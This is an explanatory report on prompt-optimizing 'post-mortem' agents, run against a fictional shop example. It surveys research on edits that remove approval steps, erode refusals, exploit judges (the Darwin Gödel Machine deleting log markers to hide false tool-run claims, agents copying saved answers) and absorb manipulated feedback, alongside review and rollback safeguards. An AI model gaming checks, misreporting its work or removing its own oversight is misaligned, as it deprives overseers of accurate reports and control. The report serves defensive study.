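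The explanation that comes with an edit can also mislead reviewers, because a language model can write a convincing case for a useless change. In Wang, Chen and colleagues' board-game experiment, models justified a needless component by citing rule violations that had never happened. A reviewer who read the explanation but not the log would have had little reason to doubt it.

An accurate explanation doesn't guarantee a useful edit either. An instruction to make sure that the refund policy is current would rest on a correct diagnosis and sound sensible. To reject it, the reviewer has to know that the harness supplies only one document.

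### What reading can settle

A knowledgeable reader can tell from the text of an edit whether it fits what the company wants, but finding out how the model responds to it requires repeated runs.

| A reader can judge | Only repeated runs can show |
|---|---|
| Whether the new text matches company policy | How reliably the model follows it |
| Whether it covers more cases than it should | How much it changes other conversations |
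| Whether it contradicts an existing rule | Which of the two rules the model follows |
| Whether it contains answers to test questions | Whether the gain carries over to new tasks |
| Whether it removes a permission check | How often the agent then acts wrongly |

A member of the shop's returns team would see at once that "The refund period is 14 days" is wrong for February orders. The same line would pass a test set containing only recent orders. But nobody can tell by reading an instruction to list a customer's open orders whether it will cut wrong cancellations by 80% or 20%.

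*We Used Autoresearch on Our AI Skill* (Lotte, 2026) describes a case in which readers disagreed with the score. Autoresearch is a program that has an agent repeatedly edit a file and keeps each change that raises a score. Langfuse applied it to an instruction file that helps coding agents move prompts from a customer's code into Langfuse. The score, measured across six test codebases, was weighted 50% for correctness, 30% for completeness and 20% for efficiency. It rose from 0.35 to 0.824 after 14 experiments.

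When the team read the new file, they found three kinds of harmful change:

- **A missing approval step.** The original instructions told the agent to present its plan and wait for the user's approval. The tests had no user, so the agent waited forever and scored zero for correctness on three codebases. Deleting the step raised all three scores to 1, the largest gain of the whole run. For real customers, the step is a safeguard.
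- **Missing features.** The optimizer removed the instructions for two features that none of the six codebases tested.
- **Outdated information.** The new version let the agent skip fetching the current documentation. This saved time in the tests, but the agent would follow old instructions after Langfuse changed its product.

The team also found some useful edits, such as an instruction to list every prompt in the codebase before changing any code. They kept those and discarded the rest. They recognized the harmful edits because they knew how customers use the product. This is one company's experience, without a comparison group, but it shows that reviewers can apply knowledge that the score doesn't reflect.

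### How well people review machine-written changes

Few experiments seem to have directly tested how well people judge prompt changes that a machine proposes for an agent. A relevant experiment would mix harmful edits with good ones and count how many of each the reviewers approve.

In a related experiment, Wang, Yurechko and Zhang (2025, *Promptimizer*) had 16 social-media users try two prompt optimizers for comment filters. One was fully automatic. The other let users choose which mistakes mattered most, review common patterns of failure and select among proposed edits. All 16 preferred the second for refining a filter, and they found its edits easier to understand, but the resulting filters performed about equally well. The participants were also judging their own preferences, on which they are the authority, whereas a reviewer at the shop has to predict how an agent will treat thousands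 of other people.

Research on self-improving harnesses doesn't establish whether human reviewers catch harmful edits. *HarnessX* can require human approval for edits above a chosen risk level, but Chen and colleagues never used this feature in their experiments, so their results don't show whether a person would have stopped the edits that later caused regressions.

There is better data on the review of AI-written code, although code differs from prompts in the ways described above. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 *pull requests* at a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output per engineer with AI. Pull requests are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they become part of the product. By April 2026, about 90% of them carried the company's label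 for AI-written work. The total number of pull requests had reached 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had reached only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer handled about twice as many.

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
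| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. The share of human-reviewed changes with a written comment fell from 44% to 31%.

This doesn't prove that reviewers missed more faults. They may have read changes carefully and approved them without comment, and the share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly. He and colleagues warn that reversals are a crude measure because they don't account for unnoticed defects or code that will be hard to maintain. The company favoured AI and placed no limit on spending for AI tools, so its experience may not be typical.

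*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. He and colleagues cite older research on the risk that people come to rely too much on automated systems when they can't keep up with them. Their own evidence is mixed. After the goal was set, AI-written changes took about 20% longer from first human review to acceptance than the same author's other changes of similar size, and they drew about 9% more human comments. Reviewers evidently didn't approve all of them without scrutiny, but the records can't show how closely anyone read the changes they approved without comment.

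A post-mortem agent could create the same overload. A prompt edit may be only one sentence long, but checking the reason for it means reading traces. The experts who labelled Who&When took about 27 minutes per trace. At that rate, checking the causes of seven cited failures would take more than three hours. A reviewer could check seven highlighted quotations in a few minutes, but that would confirm only that the failures happened, not that the diagnosis is right.

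### Two prompt changes that harmed a product

People, not post-mortem agents, made the following two changes, but they show how a short edit can get past tests or the review process.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains why the company's coding agent got worse for some users in March and April 2026. Anthropic found three causes, including an edit to the system prompt. Its new model, Claude Opus 4.7, tended to write at length. On 16 April, Anthropic released a prompt line that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and the final response to 100 words, unless the task required more detail.

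A reviewer would have had little reason to object, because the line was clear, addressed a real problem, and allowed an exception. Several weeks of internal testing had found no regressions. While investigating users' complaints, Anthropic ran a wider set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each one. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April, four days after releasing it, and attributed the harm to its combination with other prompt changes.

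The original tests may have covered the wrong tasks or too few of them, and Anthropic doesn't say how many they covered. If the drop was three percentage points, a team would need about 1,500 tasks, with one attempt per version, for an 80% chance of detecting it. This assumes the same variances as the earlier example, where detecting a five-point gain took 550 tasks. Finding no drop on a few hundred tasks would be weak evidence that there wasn't one.

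The other two causes made the investigation harder. Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning, and a bug kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Each problem affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like a general decline and were at first hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in feedback. The bug was in code, yet it had passed several human and automated reviews and automated tests. When Anthropic later ran its automated reviewer on the faulty changes, Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 didn't. This result is encouraging for automated review, but Anthropic already knew about the bug when it ran the test.

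Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, failed in a more obvious way. Early on 14 May 2025, someone changed the prompt of the version that replies to posts on X. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI said the unauthorized change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa even when users asked about something else, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

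xAI acknowledged that whoever made the change had circumvented its review process for prompts. It restored the previous version and promised to publish its prompts, tighten its review process and set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock. The Decoder notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorized change for a similar incident in February.

A competent reviewer would probably have rejected the Grok instruction at a glance, but the person who changed the prompt bypassed review. Better test results would not have helped. xAI needed a technical barrier to stop anyone from publishing a prompt without approval.

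### A workable procedure

The following procedure draws on these cases and on the controls that Anthropic and Pydantic describe. No experiment has tested it as a whole.

1. **Save complete versions.** Logfire stores each version of a prompt as a snapshot that nobody can alter, together with the model, settings and tool definitions. It also records on each trace which version served that run. The shop would need to save its policy documents and selection rule too, because the same prompt behaves differently with different documents.

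2. **Change one thing at a time.** If a release contains five edits and performance drops, the team has to remove them one by one to find the cause. Edits that work only together can go into the same release, but the reviewer should see why they belong together.

3. **Write down a prediction before testing.** For the new selection rule, the shop might predict that every April order gets the 14-day answer and every February order still gets 30 days. A good record of predictions isn't enough to justify approval, however. In HarnessX's customer-service runs, 41 of 45 predicted changes in task results had come true before the reminder that caused the sharp drop.

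4. **Show successes as well as failures.** Besides the failing traces, the reviewer should see similar conversations that went well, with results before and after the edit. The team should also limit how many proposals each reviewer receives, so that there is time to open the traces.

5. **Release in stages.** Staff can use the new version first, followed by a small share of customers and then everyone. Engineers call the release to a small share a *canary*.

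6. **Choose the conditions for rollback in advance.** For example, the shop could restore the old version if it confirms two wrong refund periods in the canary.

A canary has to run long enough to reveal the failures that matter. In Pydantic's example, the developer watches it for five minutes before releasing the new prompt to everyone. The summarizer had handled 40,000 runs, and its prompt hadn't changed for three months. If those runs were spread evenly over that period, a canary with 10% of the traffic would receive about one document every half hour. Five minutes might be enough to discover that every request crashes, but not that one summary in twenty is wrong. Wrong summaries also raise no error message, so a steady error rate wouldn't show that the summaries are correct.

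Suppose the shop has 1,000 conversations a day and sends 100 of them to the new version. If the edit doubles the failure rate from 2% to 4%, the shop needs about 450 conversations with the new version for an 80% chance of detecting the increase, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. That takes four or five days if the shop recognizes every failure immediately. Complaints can take weeks, so the shop would do better to have someone check a random sample of the new version's conversations against the policy each day.

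Rollback can also be less complete than it appears. In Logfire, the developer can move the "production" label back to an earlier version with immediate effect, but this doesn't recover refunds the agent has already issued or correct what it has told customers. The shop would have to use the version recorded on each trace to find the people affected. Returning to an old version also discards every edit made since. If the team removes only one line and keeps the later edits, it needs to test the new combination of edits.

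Edits need stricter approval, whatever their scores, if they change which tools the agent may use, when it must ask for confirmation, when it hands a conversation to a person, or what it must refuse to do. The shop could keep these rules in a separate file and require two people to approve any change to it, including someone responsible for the policy. Any edit to that file would then trigger the stricter review, however the post-mortem agent described the risk. This matters because an optimizer could easily describe removing Langfuse's approval step as an efficiency improvement.

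The post-mortem agent should be able to submit a draft but not publish it. In Lotte's demonstration, Claude published the new prompt itself after receiving permission, so it evidently had the access to publish without permission. Any engineer on duty, however, should be able to roll back to an approved version without waiting for a second signature.

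## How rewritten prompts can make an agent less safe

An edit can pass an acceptance gate because it helps the agent solve more tasks, yet also make the agent more likely to help with a harmful request, reveal private information or act without permission. The shop's tests check whether the agent tells customers the right refund period, but they don't check whether it would give one customer's address to another unless someone adds a test for that.

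### Safety behaviour erodes when only task success counts

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied what happens to safety when agents improve themselves on ordinary tasks. They use the word *misevolution* for self-improvement that has harmful side effects even though nobody is attacking the agent. They tested four routes by which an agent can change:

- *Model*: the model trains further on tasks that it generated or chose itself.
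- *Memory*: the agent stores lessons or records from earlier runs and reads them before new ones.
- *Tool*: the agent writes tools and reuses them, or adopts code from the internet.
- *Workflow*: an optimizer rearranges the model calls that produce an answer.

Memory and workflow are the routes closest to prompt editing, because they don't change the model's weights. A stored lesson is text in the model's input, like a rule in the system prompt, and a workflow optimizer controls which prompts run and what happens to their outputs. The table shows how often the agents refused or carried out requests for harmful code from the RedCode-Gen benchmark. The last column shows the results after the researchers added a cautionary instruction.

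| Route and model | Measure | Before | After | With added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, Qwen3-Coder-480B | Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory, Qwen3-Coder-480B | Carried out | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow, Qwen2.5-72B | Refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow, Qwen2.5-72B | Carried out | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

In the memory experiment, a coding agent spent three rounds fixing software bugs and summarizing the strategies that worked. With those summaries in its input, it refused far fewer harmful requests. The experiment compared it only with an agent that had no added text, so it doesn't show whether the lessons caused the drop or whether any long passage about writing code would have made the model more willing to write it. A cautionary instruction to treat the memories as references and decide for itself reversed 12.5 points of the 45-point drop in refusals.

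A second memory experiment is closer to the shop's situation. The researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and their ratings, followed by a new request. They gave these to seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In 71.8% of cases on average, the models chose an action that had earned good ratings but harmed the user or the company. Without the histories, they never did. A cautionary instruction reduced the rate to 51.4%. Because the researchers designed the histories to tempt the models, these figures show how susceptible the models are, not how often the problem arises in practice.

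In a simulation of 100 rounds of customer service, an agent running on Qwen2.5-72B behaved well until some point between rounds 50 and 60, when it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It began to associate refunds with high ratings, and its safety score on ten test queries fell sharply. This is a single simulation, but a post-mortem agent that reads customer ratings could draw the same lesson and write it into the system prompt, where it would apply to every customer.

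In the workflow experiment, 20 rounds of optimization for programming tasks produced a workflow that looked harmless. It generates three answers independently, and a further model call chooses among them. Shao and colleagues found that this last call could choose a more detailed answer even when it was more harmful, and a refusal contains little detail. If the model refuses 36.3% of the time and the three attempts are independent, all three will be refusals only 0.363³ = 4.8% of the time, close to the workflow's observed refusal rate of 5.6%. But the researchers used settings that make a model's answers vary little, so the three attempts would often have agreed, and the selection step may not explain the whole drop in refusals.

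Shao and colleagues found that safety fell in every model they tested that had been trained on data it generated itself. A round of safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) found a similar decline in safety in three model families, whose refusal rates fell from 96–99% to about 70–75% over 500 training steps.

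Tests involving tools show that agents are poor at vetting code. Eight models worked through 25 pairs of tasks, in which they could build a tool for the first task and reuse it in a riskier second one. On average, they handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time. When the researchers hid malicious code in popular open-source projects, the best of six models rejected it only 7.3% of the time. Telling that model to assess the project's safety first raised its rejection rate to 69.0%. The tests had no baseline from before self-improvement, so they don't show that self-improvement made agents worse at vetting code.

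### Experiments that edit the instructions themselves

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tests prompt edits more directly. The agent is a personal assistant for a fictional user, with access to simulated email, calendars, finances and health records. It first works through ordinary tasks and receives feedback, and as it does so it may edit its memory procedures, its tools, or its "controller files", which hold its policies and make up its system prompt. The researchers then freeze the agent and compare it with an unedited copy on new tasks that can be completed safely.

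Across three models and all three kinds of edit, the edited agents completed 47.2% of the final tasks, compared with 35.7% for the unedited agents. The edited agents behaved unsafely in 316 of 720 tests (43.9%), while the unedited agents never did. Edits to the controller files led to 93 failures in 240 tests.

The 0% failure rate for unedited agents is partly a result of the method, because an automated search repeatedly rewrote the tasks to find ones where the edited agent failed and the unedited one didn't. Across all 3,435 candidate tasks the search tried, the edited agents failed 32.2% of the time and the unedited agents 24.3%. This 7.9-point gap is a better indication of the effect than the 44-point gap, although it still comes from a search for failures. Neither gap measures the share of prompt edits that cause harm.

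Das and colleagues also report that many of the failures from controller edits involved a rule containing "always", "default" or "all future", which took priority over a safety notice at the top of the file. Such a rule had usually been useful for the task that prompted it. The same thing could happen at the shop if customers complained about incomplete answers and the post-mortem agent wrote, "Always include the full order record." The shop's agent might then give a customer's order record to a neighbour who asked about a delivery. This is a good reason to limit the use of words like "always", as Logfire's optimizer does.

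The team built a monitor that reads the agent's written reasoning before its answer goes out. In a test on 192 runs by Kimi K2.5, it stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught 90.0% of the harmful outputs that came from controller edits, but only 54.8% of those from tools, where the reasoning can look harmless while the tool leaks the data. False alarms would be a bigger problem in production. If 1% of runs were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, only about 7% of the monitor's flags would be correct. The monitor also requires access to the model's reasoning, which some providers encrypt or summarize.

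Another way to protect safety is to measure it separately when choosing edits. *Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) tested this with coding agents, whose code had to pass its tests and resist known exploits. When the team selected edits only for working code, security on unfamiliar kinds of tasks fell below that of the unedited agent, by 3.4 points on one benchmark and 7.1 on the other. Those test sets had 30 and 28 tasks, so the drops amount to about one and two tasks. These results agree with the other studies but would be weak evidence alone.

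Yu and colleagues' system keeps several versions of the harness, each with its own weighting of the two goals. For a harness *H*, let *f*ⱼ(*H*) be its score on goal *j*, *z*ⱼ the best score that any version has reached on that goal, and λⱼ the goal's weight. The system prefers the harness with the lowest value of

max over *j* of λⱼ × |*z*ⱼ − *f*ⱼ(*H*)|,

which is its largest weighted shortfall. Suppose that the best scores so far are 95 on both goals. Harness A scores 95 for working code and 55 for security, while harness B scores 78 and 70. A simple average prefers A, by 75 to 74. With equal weights of ½, A's largest shortfall is 20 and B's is 12.5, so the system prefers B. A gain in one goal can't hide a serious loss in the other.

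On the unfamiliar tasks, the full system improved security over the unedited agent by 20.0 and 10.7 points, or about six and three tasks. Some of that gain came from features other than the selection rule, such as keeping general tools separate from those made for one benchmark. When the researchers varied only the selection rule, 76.7% of answers on the development tasks both worked and were secure under the system's own rule, compared with 70.0% under a weighted average and 60.0% under a rule that required a minimum level of security. A minimum doesn't reward further improvements in security once the requirement is met.

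### Edits that exploit the measure

Adding safety tests helps only if passing them means the agent is safe. Every acceptance gate relies on a score that stands in for what the developers want, and an optimizer may raise the score without improving the agent. Researchers call this *reward hacking*.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) explains when an inaccurate score is dangerous. The clearest sign of trouble is an edit that raises the agent's measured average quality while lowering its true average quality, though an edit that raises the measured quality and leaves the true quality unchanged also misleads. A judge that gives every answer half a point too much does no harm, because it still ranks the answers correctly. But if a judge overrates one kind of answer, an optimizer that keeps whatever scores highest will gradually favour that kind, even without any intent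 to cheat.

Wahi's *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes cases from several months of running prompt-optimization loops on contract review, legal compliance and code quality:

| What happened | Measured result | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| An edit deleted the rubric from a prompt for rating code, and the software replaced the unreadable ratings with a default of 3 out of 5 | Average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 | The prompt no longer rated anything |
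| An edit made the agent explain its findings in the judge's preferred vocabulary | Explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0% | The agent identified defects no more precisely |
| A faulty label marked a contract without its required tax clauses as compliant | An edit improved agreement with the labels | The edit deleted correct rules about tax |
| Task agents found and copied saved answers from earlier tests | 47 of 47 cases passed | 68.1% passed without access to the files |

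In the third case, the optimizer treated a correct answer as a failure because the label was wrong, then changed the prompt to prevent that answer. No loophole was involved. A post-mortem agent at the shop would make the same mistake if the tests still contained the old refund period.

An impossible test case exposed the copied answers. It mistakenly required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. No agent would do this by honest analysis, yet the cheating agents passed. Wahi now includes such cases deliberately, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation. This takes little effort, but an agent that copied only some of the answers might escape detection. Running the task agents without file access made copying impossible and is the only one of these safeguards with a clear measured effect, the fall from 100% to 68.1%.

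Wahi's system, PROCTOR, also runs simple programmed checks on every edit. They limit the number of changes, confirm that the output format still works, and search for instructions to read files or run commands. A model then reviews the edit but cannot approve anything the programmed checks rejected. In about 50 rounds, the safeguards rejected or reversed 13 changes. Six had passed both the programmed checks and the model's review but lowered the score when the system ran the tests, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Wahi did not compare PROCTOR with a version that lacked the safeguards. The evidence also comes from one author, one family of models and mostly small test sets, so it shows that these failures can happen but not how common they are.

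The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that improves itself by modifying its own codebase, defeated a check on its false claims. Its developers reported in 2025 that the agent sometimes claimed to have run tools, such as a project's tests, when it hadn't. They asked it to reduce these false claims and scored each version with a program that looked for special markers in the logs. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers, although the developers had told it not to. The false claims continued, but the program could no longer detect them. The developers discovered this because they had kept a record of every change to the code.

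Checks on the text of an edit catch only some of these problems. For example, HarnessEvolve's screen for leaked answers targets copying, so it would probably pass an edit that only adopts phrases the judge scores highly. A second measure that the optimizer has no access to is harder to exploit. In the vocabulary example, precision in finding defects was such a measure, and it didn't change while the judge's score more than tripled.

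### When text from outside becomes a standing instruction

The post-mortem agent reads traces, which contain text the developers didn't write, including customers' messages, web pages and tool results. If the agent mistakes such text for a reliable fact or an instruction, it may copy it into the system prompt. A false statement that would have affected one conversation then affects every conversation, with the authority of the company's own instructions.

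A rewritten prompt can make an agent less safe even if nobody intends harm. Suppose several customers tell a shop's agent that an employee promised them 60 days to return an item. A post-mortem agent looking for the cause of their complaints might conclude that the policy is 60 days. An attacker could also try to plant text or ratings that lead to a specific change in the prompt.

Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, found that prompt optimizers are much more vulnerable to manipulated feedback than to manipulated queries. On HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, manipulated feedback raised the success rate of those requests by up to 48 percentage points. A simple attack with false scores, which required no access to the real scoring model, raised it by 23 points. A defence called highlighting cut that increase to 7 points without making the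 optimized prompts less useful.

These experiments tested prompt optimizers, not post-mortem agents that read production traces, so the size of the risk to the shop is uncertain. They still suggest that ratings and critiques in a loop need at least as much protection as the conversations themselves. A team may trust ratings more because they look like data rather than text. LangSmith Engine sensibly never creates an issue from a user's rating alone.

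The way the problem arises suggests a few other precautions, though these studies didn't measure their effects. A team could require the post-mortem agent to support any statement about company policy with a policy document, not a customer's message. The review request could show who wrote each piece of text that the edit relies on. The team could also require evidence from several unrelated customers before changing a rule, which would make it harder for one person to influence the prompt but wouldn't stop a group.

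### What a post-mortem agent should not be able to change

A post-mortem agent that can edit its own instructions, tests or permissions could remove the safeguards that apply to it. It might do so without aiming to weaken them, as when Langfuse's optimizer deleted an approval step that lowered its score. In *SEABench*, Das and colleagues found edits that turned a demand for completeness or urgency into permission to skip confirmation. In tests of this kind of failure, the edited agents acted unsafely 45.0% of the time.

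Published systems differ in what they keep fixed and why:

| System | What the optimizer may change | What stays fixed | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERSE | The task agent's harness, and its own prompts, skills, tools, automatic hooks and notes | The supplied verification tools, the way the system tests and selects harnesses, and the budget for each round | Reliable checks from the start, and fair comparison between methods |
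| PROCTOR | The task agent's prompt, by proposing edits that another component applies | The programmed checks and the division of the test cases | To prevent any component from both proposing and applying a change |
| Harmony Harness | Nearly all of the task agent's harness, including its verification steps | The interface that the evaluator needs | To keep the evaluation working |

VERSE gives its optimizer the most freedom to change itself. The optimizer can build new tools on top of the supplied verification tools but cannot alter the supplied ones. Any code it writes for itself must pass a safety check and a test run before the system loads it. The optimizer receives its validation scores and a record of which validation tasks an edit fixed or broke, but never the content of those tasks. Wang and colleagues say they held the evaluation procedure and budgets fixed to make methods comparable,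 and don't present this as a safety measure. It still has a safety benefit, because an optimizer that can't change the scoring can't raise its score the way the Darwin Gödel Machine did.

Harmony Harness lets its optimizer edit the harness's verification steps, and Yu and colleagues warn that a harness may pass more tests by relaxing one of them. They rely on a separate security score to expose the damage, which works only for the kinds of damage the score measures.

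An optimizer can still exploit a fixed check. PROCTOR's optimizer may revise a rejected edit up to three times, and it retains the reviewer's objections between attempts. Wahi points out that an edit accepted on the third attempt may be better overall or only better at satisfying that reviewer. Fixed checks also need maintenance. One set of PROCTOR's instructions allowed four changes per edit, but the programmed check rejected anything above two, so the optimizer could follow its instructions and still have its edit rejected.

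No experiment described here compares post-mortem agents that can edit their own permissions with others that can't. The case for a fixed boundary rests on the incidents above, but it is strong because the boundary has few drawbacks. At the shop, the read-only storage that Shah and Kathrotia recommend for grading scripts and logs should also hold the test cases, the post-mortem agent's access rights and the rules about who approves an edit. Written instructions are not enough, since they didn't stop the Darwin Gödel Machine from tampering with the markers.

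### Are readable prompts safer than changed weights?

People who favour prompt editing have a good reply to many of these worries, which is that a person can read an optimizer's new prompt, compare it with the old version and delete the harmful part. This isn't possible when training changes a model's weights, because nobody can read what the model has learned.

Biddulph and colleagues tested this reply in *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*. They built three sets of tasks whose scoring rewarded bad behaviour, such as overstating the quality of one's own work. They compared prompts optimized for these scores using GEPA with models trained on the same scores using reinforcement learning. In one set, simulated users asked about false or speculative ideas, and the scoring rewarded agreement with users who tended to trust AI advice. GEPA's prompt explicitly instructed the model to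 look in the user's history for signs of trust in AI, and to "VALIDATE" the suspicions of trusting users while debunking those of sceptics.

In all three sets, most of the prompts that caused frequent reward hacking described it openly, while the trained models mentioned it less consistently in their written reasoning. A language model could also remove the harmful instructions from the optimized prompts, which generally reduced the bad behaviour and kept the legitimate improvements.

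However, the clean-up sometimes removed the main description of the hack but left other phrases that indirectly caused it, so the behaviour became less frequent but didn't disappear. A prompt also doesn't reveal bad habits the model already had, because the optimizer doesn't need to add instructions for them. In two of the three sets, no prompt scored as high as reinforcement learning, so prompt optimization may seem safer partly because its search is weaker. The researchers also knew what to look for because they had planted the exploits, but a reviewer at the shop would not know.

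Reading a rewritten prompt works best as a safety check when the danger is visible in the text. A reviewer would notice an instruction to flatter trusting customers, and would probably notice a 60-day return period that no policy contains. The reviewer is much less likely to see the problem with a useful-looking rule that contains the word "always", or with a workflow that picks the best of three answers. Someone who read the coding agent's notes on fixing bugs would not have predicted that its refusal rate would fall by 45 points. Wahi makes a similar distinction between limits on the text and limits on behaviour, because the length of an edit is a poor guide to how much it changes what the agent does.

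If a reviewer misses a harmful line in a rewritten prompt, the team can still remove it later and keep the other edits. But the team has to notice the harm first, so it needs to rerun its safety tests after each edit, including edits that seem unrelated to safety.

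## Whether these loops make agents more reliable

Calling an agent "more reliable" after a post-mortem loop can mean that it scores higher on the tasks used to develop the prompt edits, that it scores higher on held-out tasks, or that it succeeds more consistently over repeated attempts at the same task. Many papers show only the first, which is weak evidence for the other two.

### Average success and consistency

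If an agent solves a task on 80% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of five successes in a row is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. To have an 80% chance of five in a row, it would need to succeed on nearly 96% of attempts.

An average over many tasks can hide very different levels of consistency:

| Agent | Average success | Five successes in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Always solves 80% of tasks and never solves the rest | 80% | 80% |
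| Solves every task on 80% of attempts | 80% | 33% |
| Solves every task on 85% of attempts | 85% | 44% |

If *p*ᵢ is the success rate on task *i*, the last column is the average of *p*ᵢ⁵ over all tasks, not the fifth power of the average. An edit that turned the first agent into the third would raise the average by five points but nearly halve the consistency. A gate that compares averages would accept that edit. The shop might prefer the first agent, because staff could learn which conversations it can't handle and take those over.

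Repeating a whole test doesn't measure consistency unless someone compares the results task by task. Wang, Ge and colleagues tested each harness in their VERSE study three times, and one harness scored 29.63% every time, or 32 of 108 tasks. The score doesn't show whether they were the same 32 tasks each time.

### VERSE's test on unseen tasks

The VERSE study (October 2026) has the broadest comparison on held-out tasks. Wang, Ge and colleagues reimplemented four published optimizers: Meta-Harness, Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE), Self-Harness and HarnessX. They ran each alone and with VERSE, which adds tools for testing a diagnosis or a draft edit and lets the optimizer revise its own instructions and code.

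The tasks came from SWE-rebench, a regularly updated collection of real software issues. Each optimizer learned from 110 Python tasks, and another 50 were used to choose which version to keep. The researchers then tested that version on 108 later Python tasks and on 107 still newer tasks in Go, Java, Python, Rust and TypeScript. Every run started from the same harness and lasted six rounds. The scores are averages of three tests.

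| Optimizer | Python tasks, alone | Python tasks, with VERSE | Newer tasks, alone | Newer tasks, with VERSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting harness) | 33.95% | – | 27.41% | – |
| Meta-Harness | 39.20% | 42.28% | 28.66% | 37.69% |
| AHE | 33.95% | 35.19% | 26.17% | 30.22% |
| Self-Harness | 29.63% | 34.88% | 29.28% | 30.22% |
| HarnessX | 32.72% | 35.80% | 27.41% | 37.69% |

Without VERSE, the four optimizers averaged 33.9% on the Python tasks, the same as the starting harness. Only Meta-Harness gained, by about six tasks, and Self-Harness lost more than four points. On the newer tasks, the four versions chosen by validation score all stayed within two points of the starting harness. The final-round version from HarnessX, which was not chosen, reached 32.09% on those tasks.

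HarnessX's 32.72% comes from retesting the starting harness, because none of the edited versions beat it on the validation tasks. The apparent loss therefore wasn't caused by the edits. The same harness scored 31.79% in another experiment. Scores from three tests of the unchanged harness thus varied by more than two points, so gaps of that size in the table are weak evidence of a real difference.

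VERSE raised the score of every optimizer on both sets of tasks, with an average gain of about three points on the Python tasks and six on the newer ones. The average is a fairer guide than the best result, 42.28%, which is the highest of four.

Progress was slow because draft edits rarely fixed the failures they targeted. In the logs of 18 runs, the optimizers used VERSE's main checking tool 170 times to try out a draft edit. In only 17 of those trials did the agent pass a previously failed task that the edit was meant to fix. In 112, it passed none of the tasks tried. In another 30, it passed only tasks it could already solve, which the optimizer had included to check for regressions. The remaining 11 trials were inconclusive.

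The optimizers' submitted edits fixed 148 validation tasks and broke 134, counting only changes that appeared again on a rerun. That is a net gain of 14 tasks over 18 runs, or less than one task in 50 per run. A similar number of other changes did not reappear on the rerun. A developer who looked only at the fixed tasks would have thought the loop was working well.

These results may not generalize far. Each row of the table comes from one run of the optimizer, and although the finished harness was tested three times, a second run might have produced a different one. The optimizer was Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model that uses 6 billion of its 176 billion parameters at a time, and a stronger model might write better edits. The reimplementations also gave all four systems the same kinds of edit and the same selection rule, so the scores don't show how HarnessX would have done with its own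 gate and its several harness variants.

A second set of experiments partly answers the concern about single runs. Using a different pair of models, the researchers repeated the whole optimization three times for each system:

| Average of three runs | SWE-rebench | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 28.7% | 37.1% |
| Four optimizers alone | 28.4% to 30.6% | 37.0% to 37.8% |
| HarnessX with VERSE | 32.8% | 40.6% |

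The pattern is the same, but the gains are smaller. Two runs of the same optimizer could differ by more than four points, which is larger than most of the differences between optimizers.

Wang, Ge and colleagues also took ten harnesses developed on SWE-rebench and used them on Terminal-Bench without further edits. All ten scored below the unedited harness. When they kept the same tasks but changed the task agent's model, the average benefit was close to zero.

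One clear exception was a harness from HarnessX with VERSE's tools, which raised Qwen3-Coder-480B from 13.9% to 21.0%. The model had been writing its code changes through the command line, where quotation marks often garbled them, and the harness added a proper editing tool. The researchers examined eight newly solved tasks, and in all of them the original run had failed because of this problem. Edits that compensated for one model's habits did not transfer in the same way, so a team that replaces its model should retest the old edits before keeping them.

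### When the post-mortem agent also rewrites itself

Before building VERSE, the researchers tested whether an optimizer would improve if it could revise its own prompts, tools and notes between rounds. They started from Meta-Harness and added this ability, a simple way to try a draft edit on a training task, or both:

| Version of Meta-Harness | Score on held-out Python tasks |
|---|---|
| Original | 39.20% |
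| Can rewrite itself | 31.79% |
| Can test drafts | 39.81% |
| Can do both | 41.05% |

The version that could rewrite itself but not test drafts never beat the starting harness on the validation tasks, so its 31.79% comes from another test of that harness. In the first round, it read the training traces, found three plausible causes of failure, and wrote a large new harness. Code meant to rescue runs that stopped too early returned output in a form that the system rejected, which caused errors in 13 of 50 validation runs. The optimizer noticed only in the next round, after the same error had appeared in 40 of 110 training runs. One trial run might have exposed the fault before the optimizer submitted the harness.

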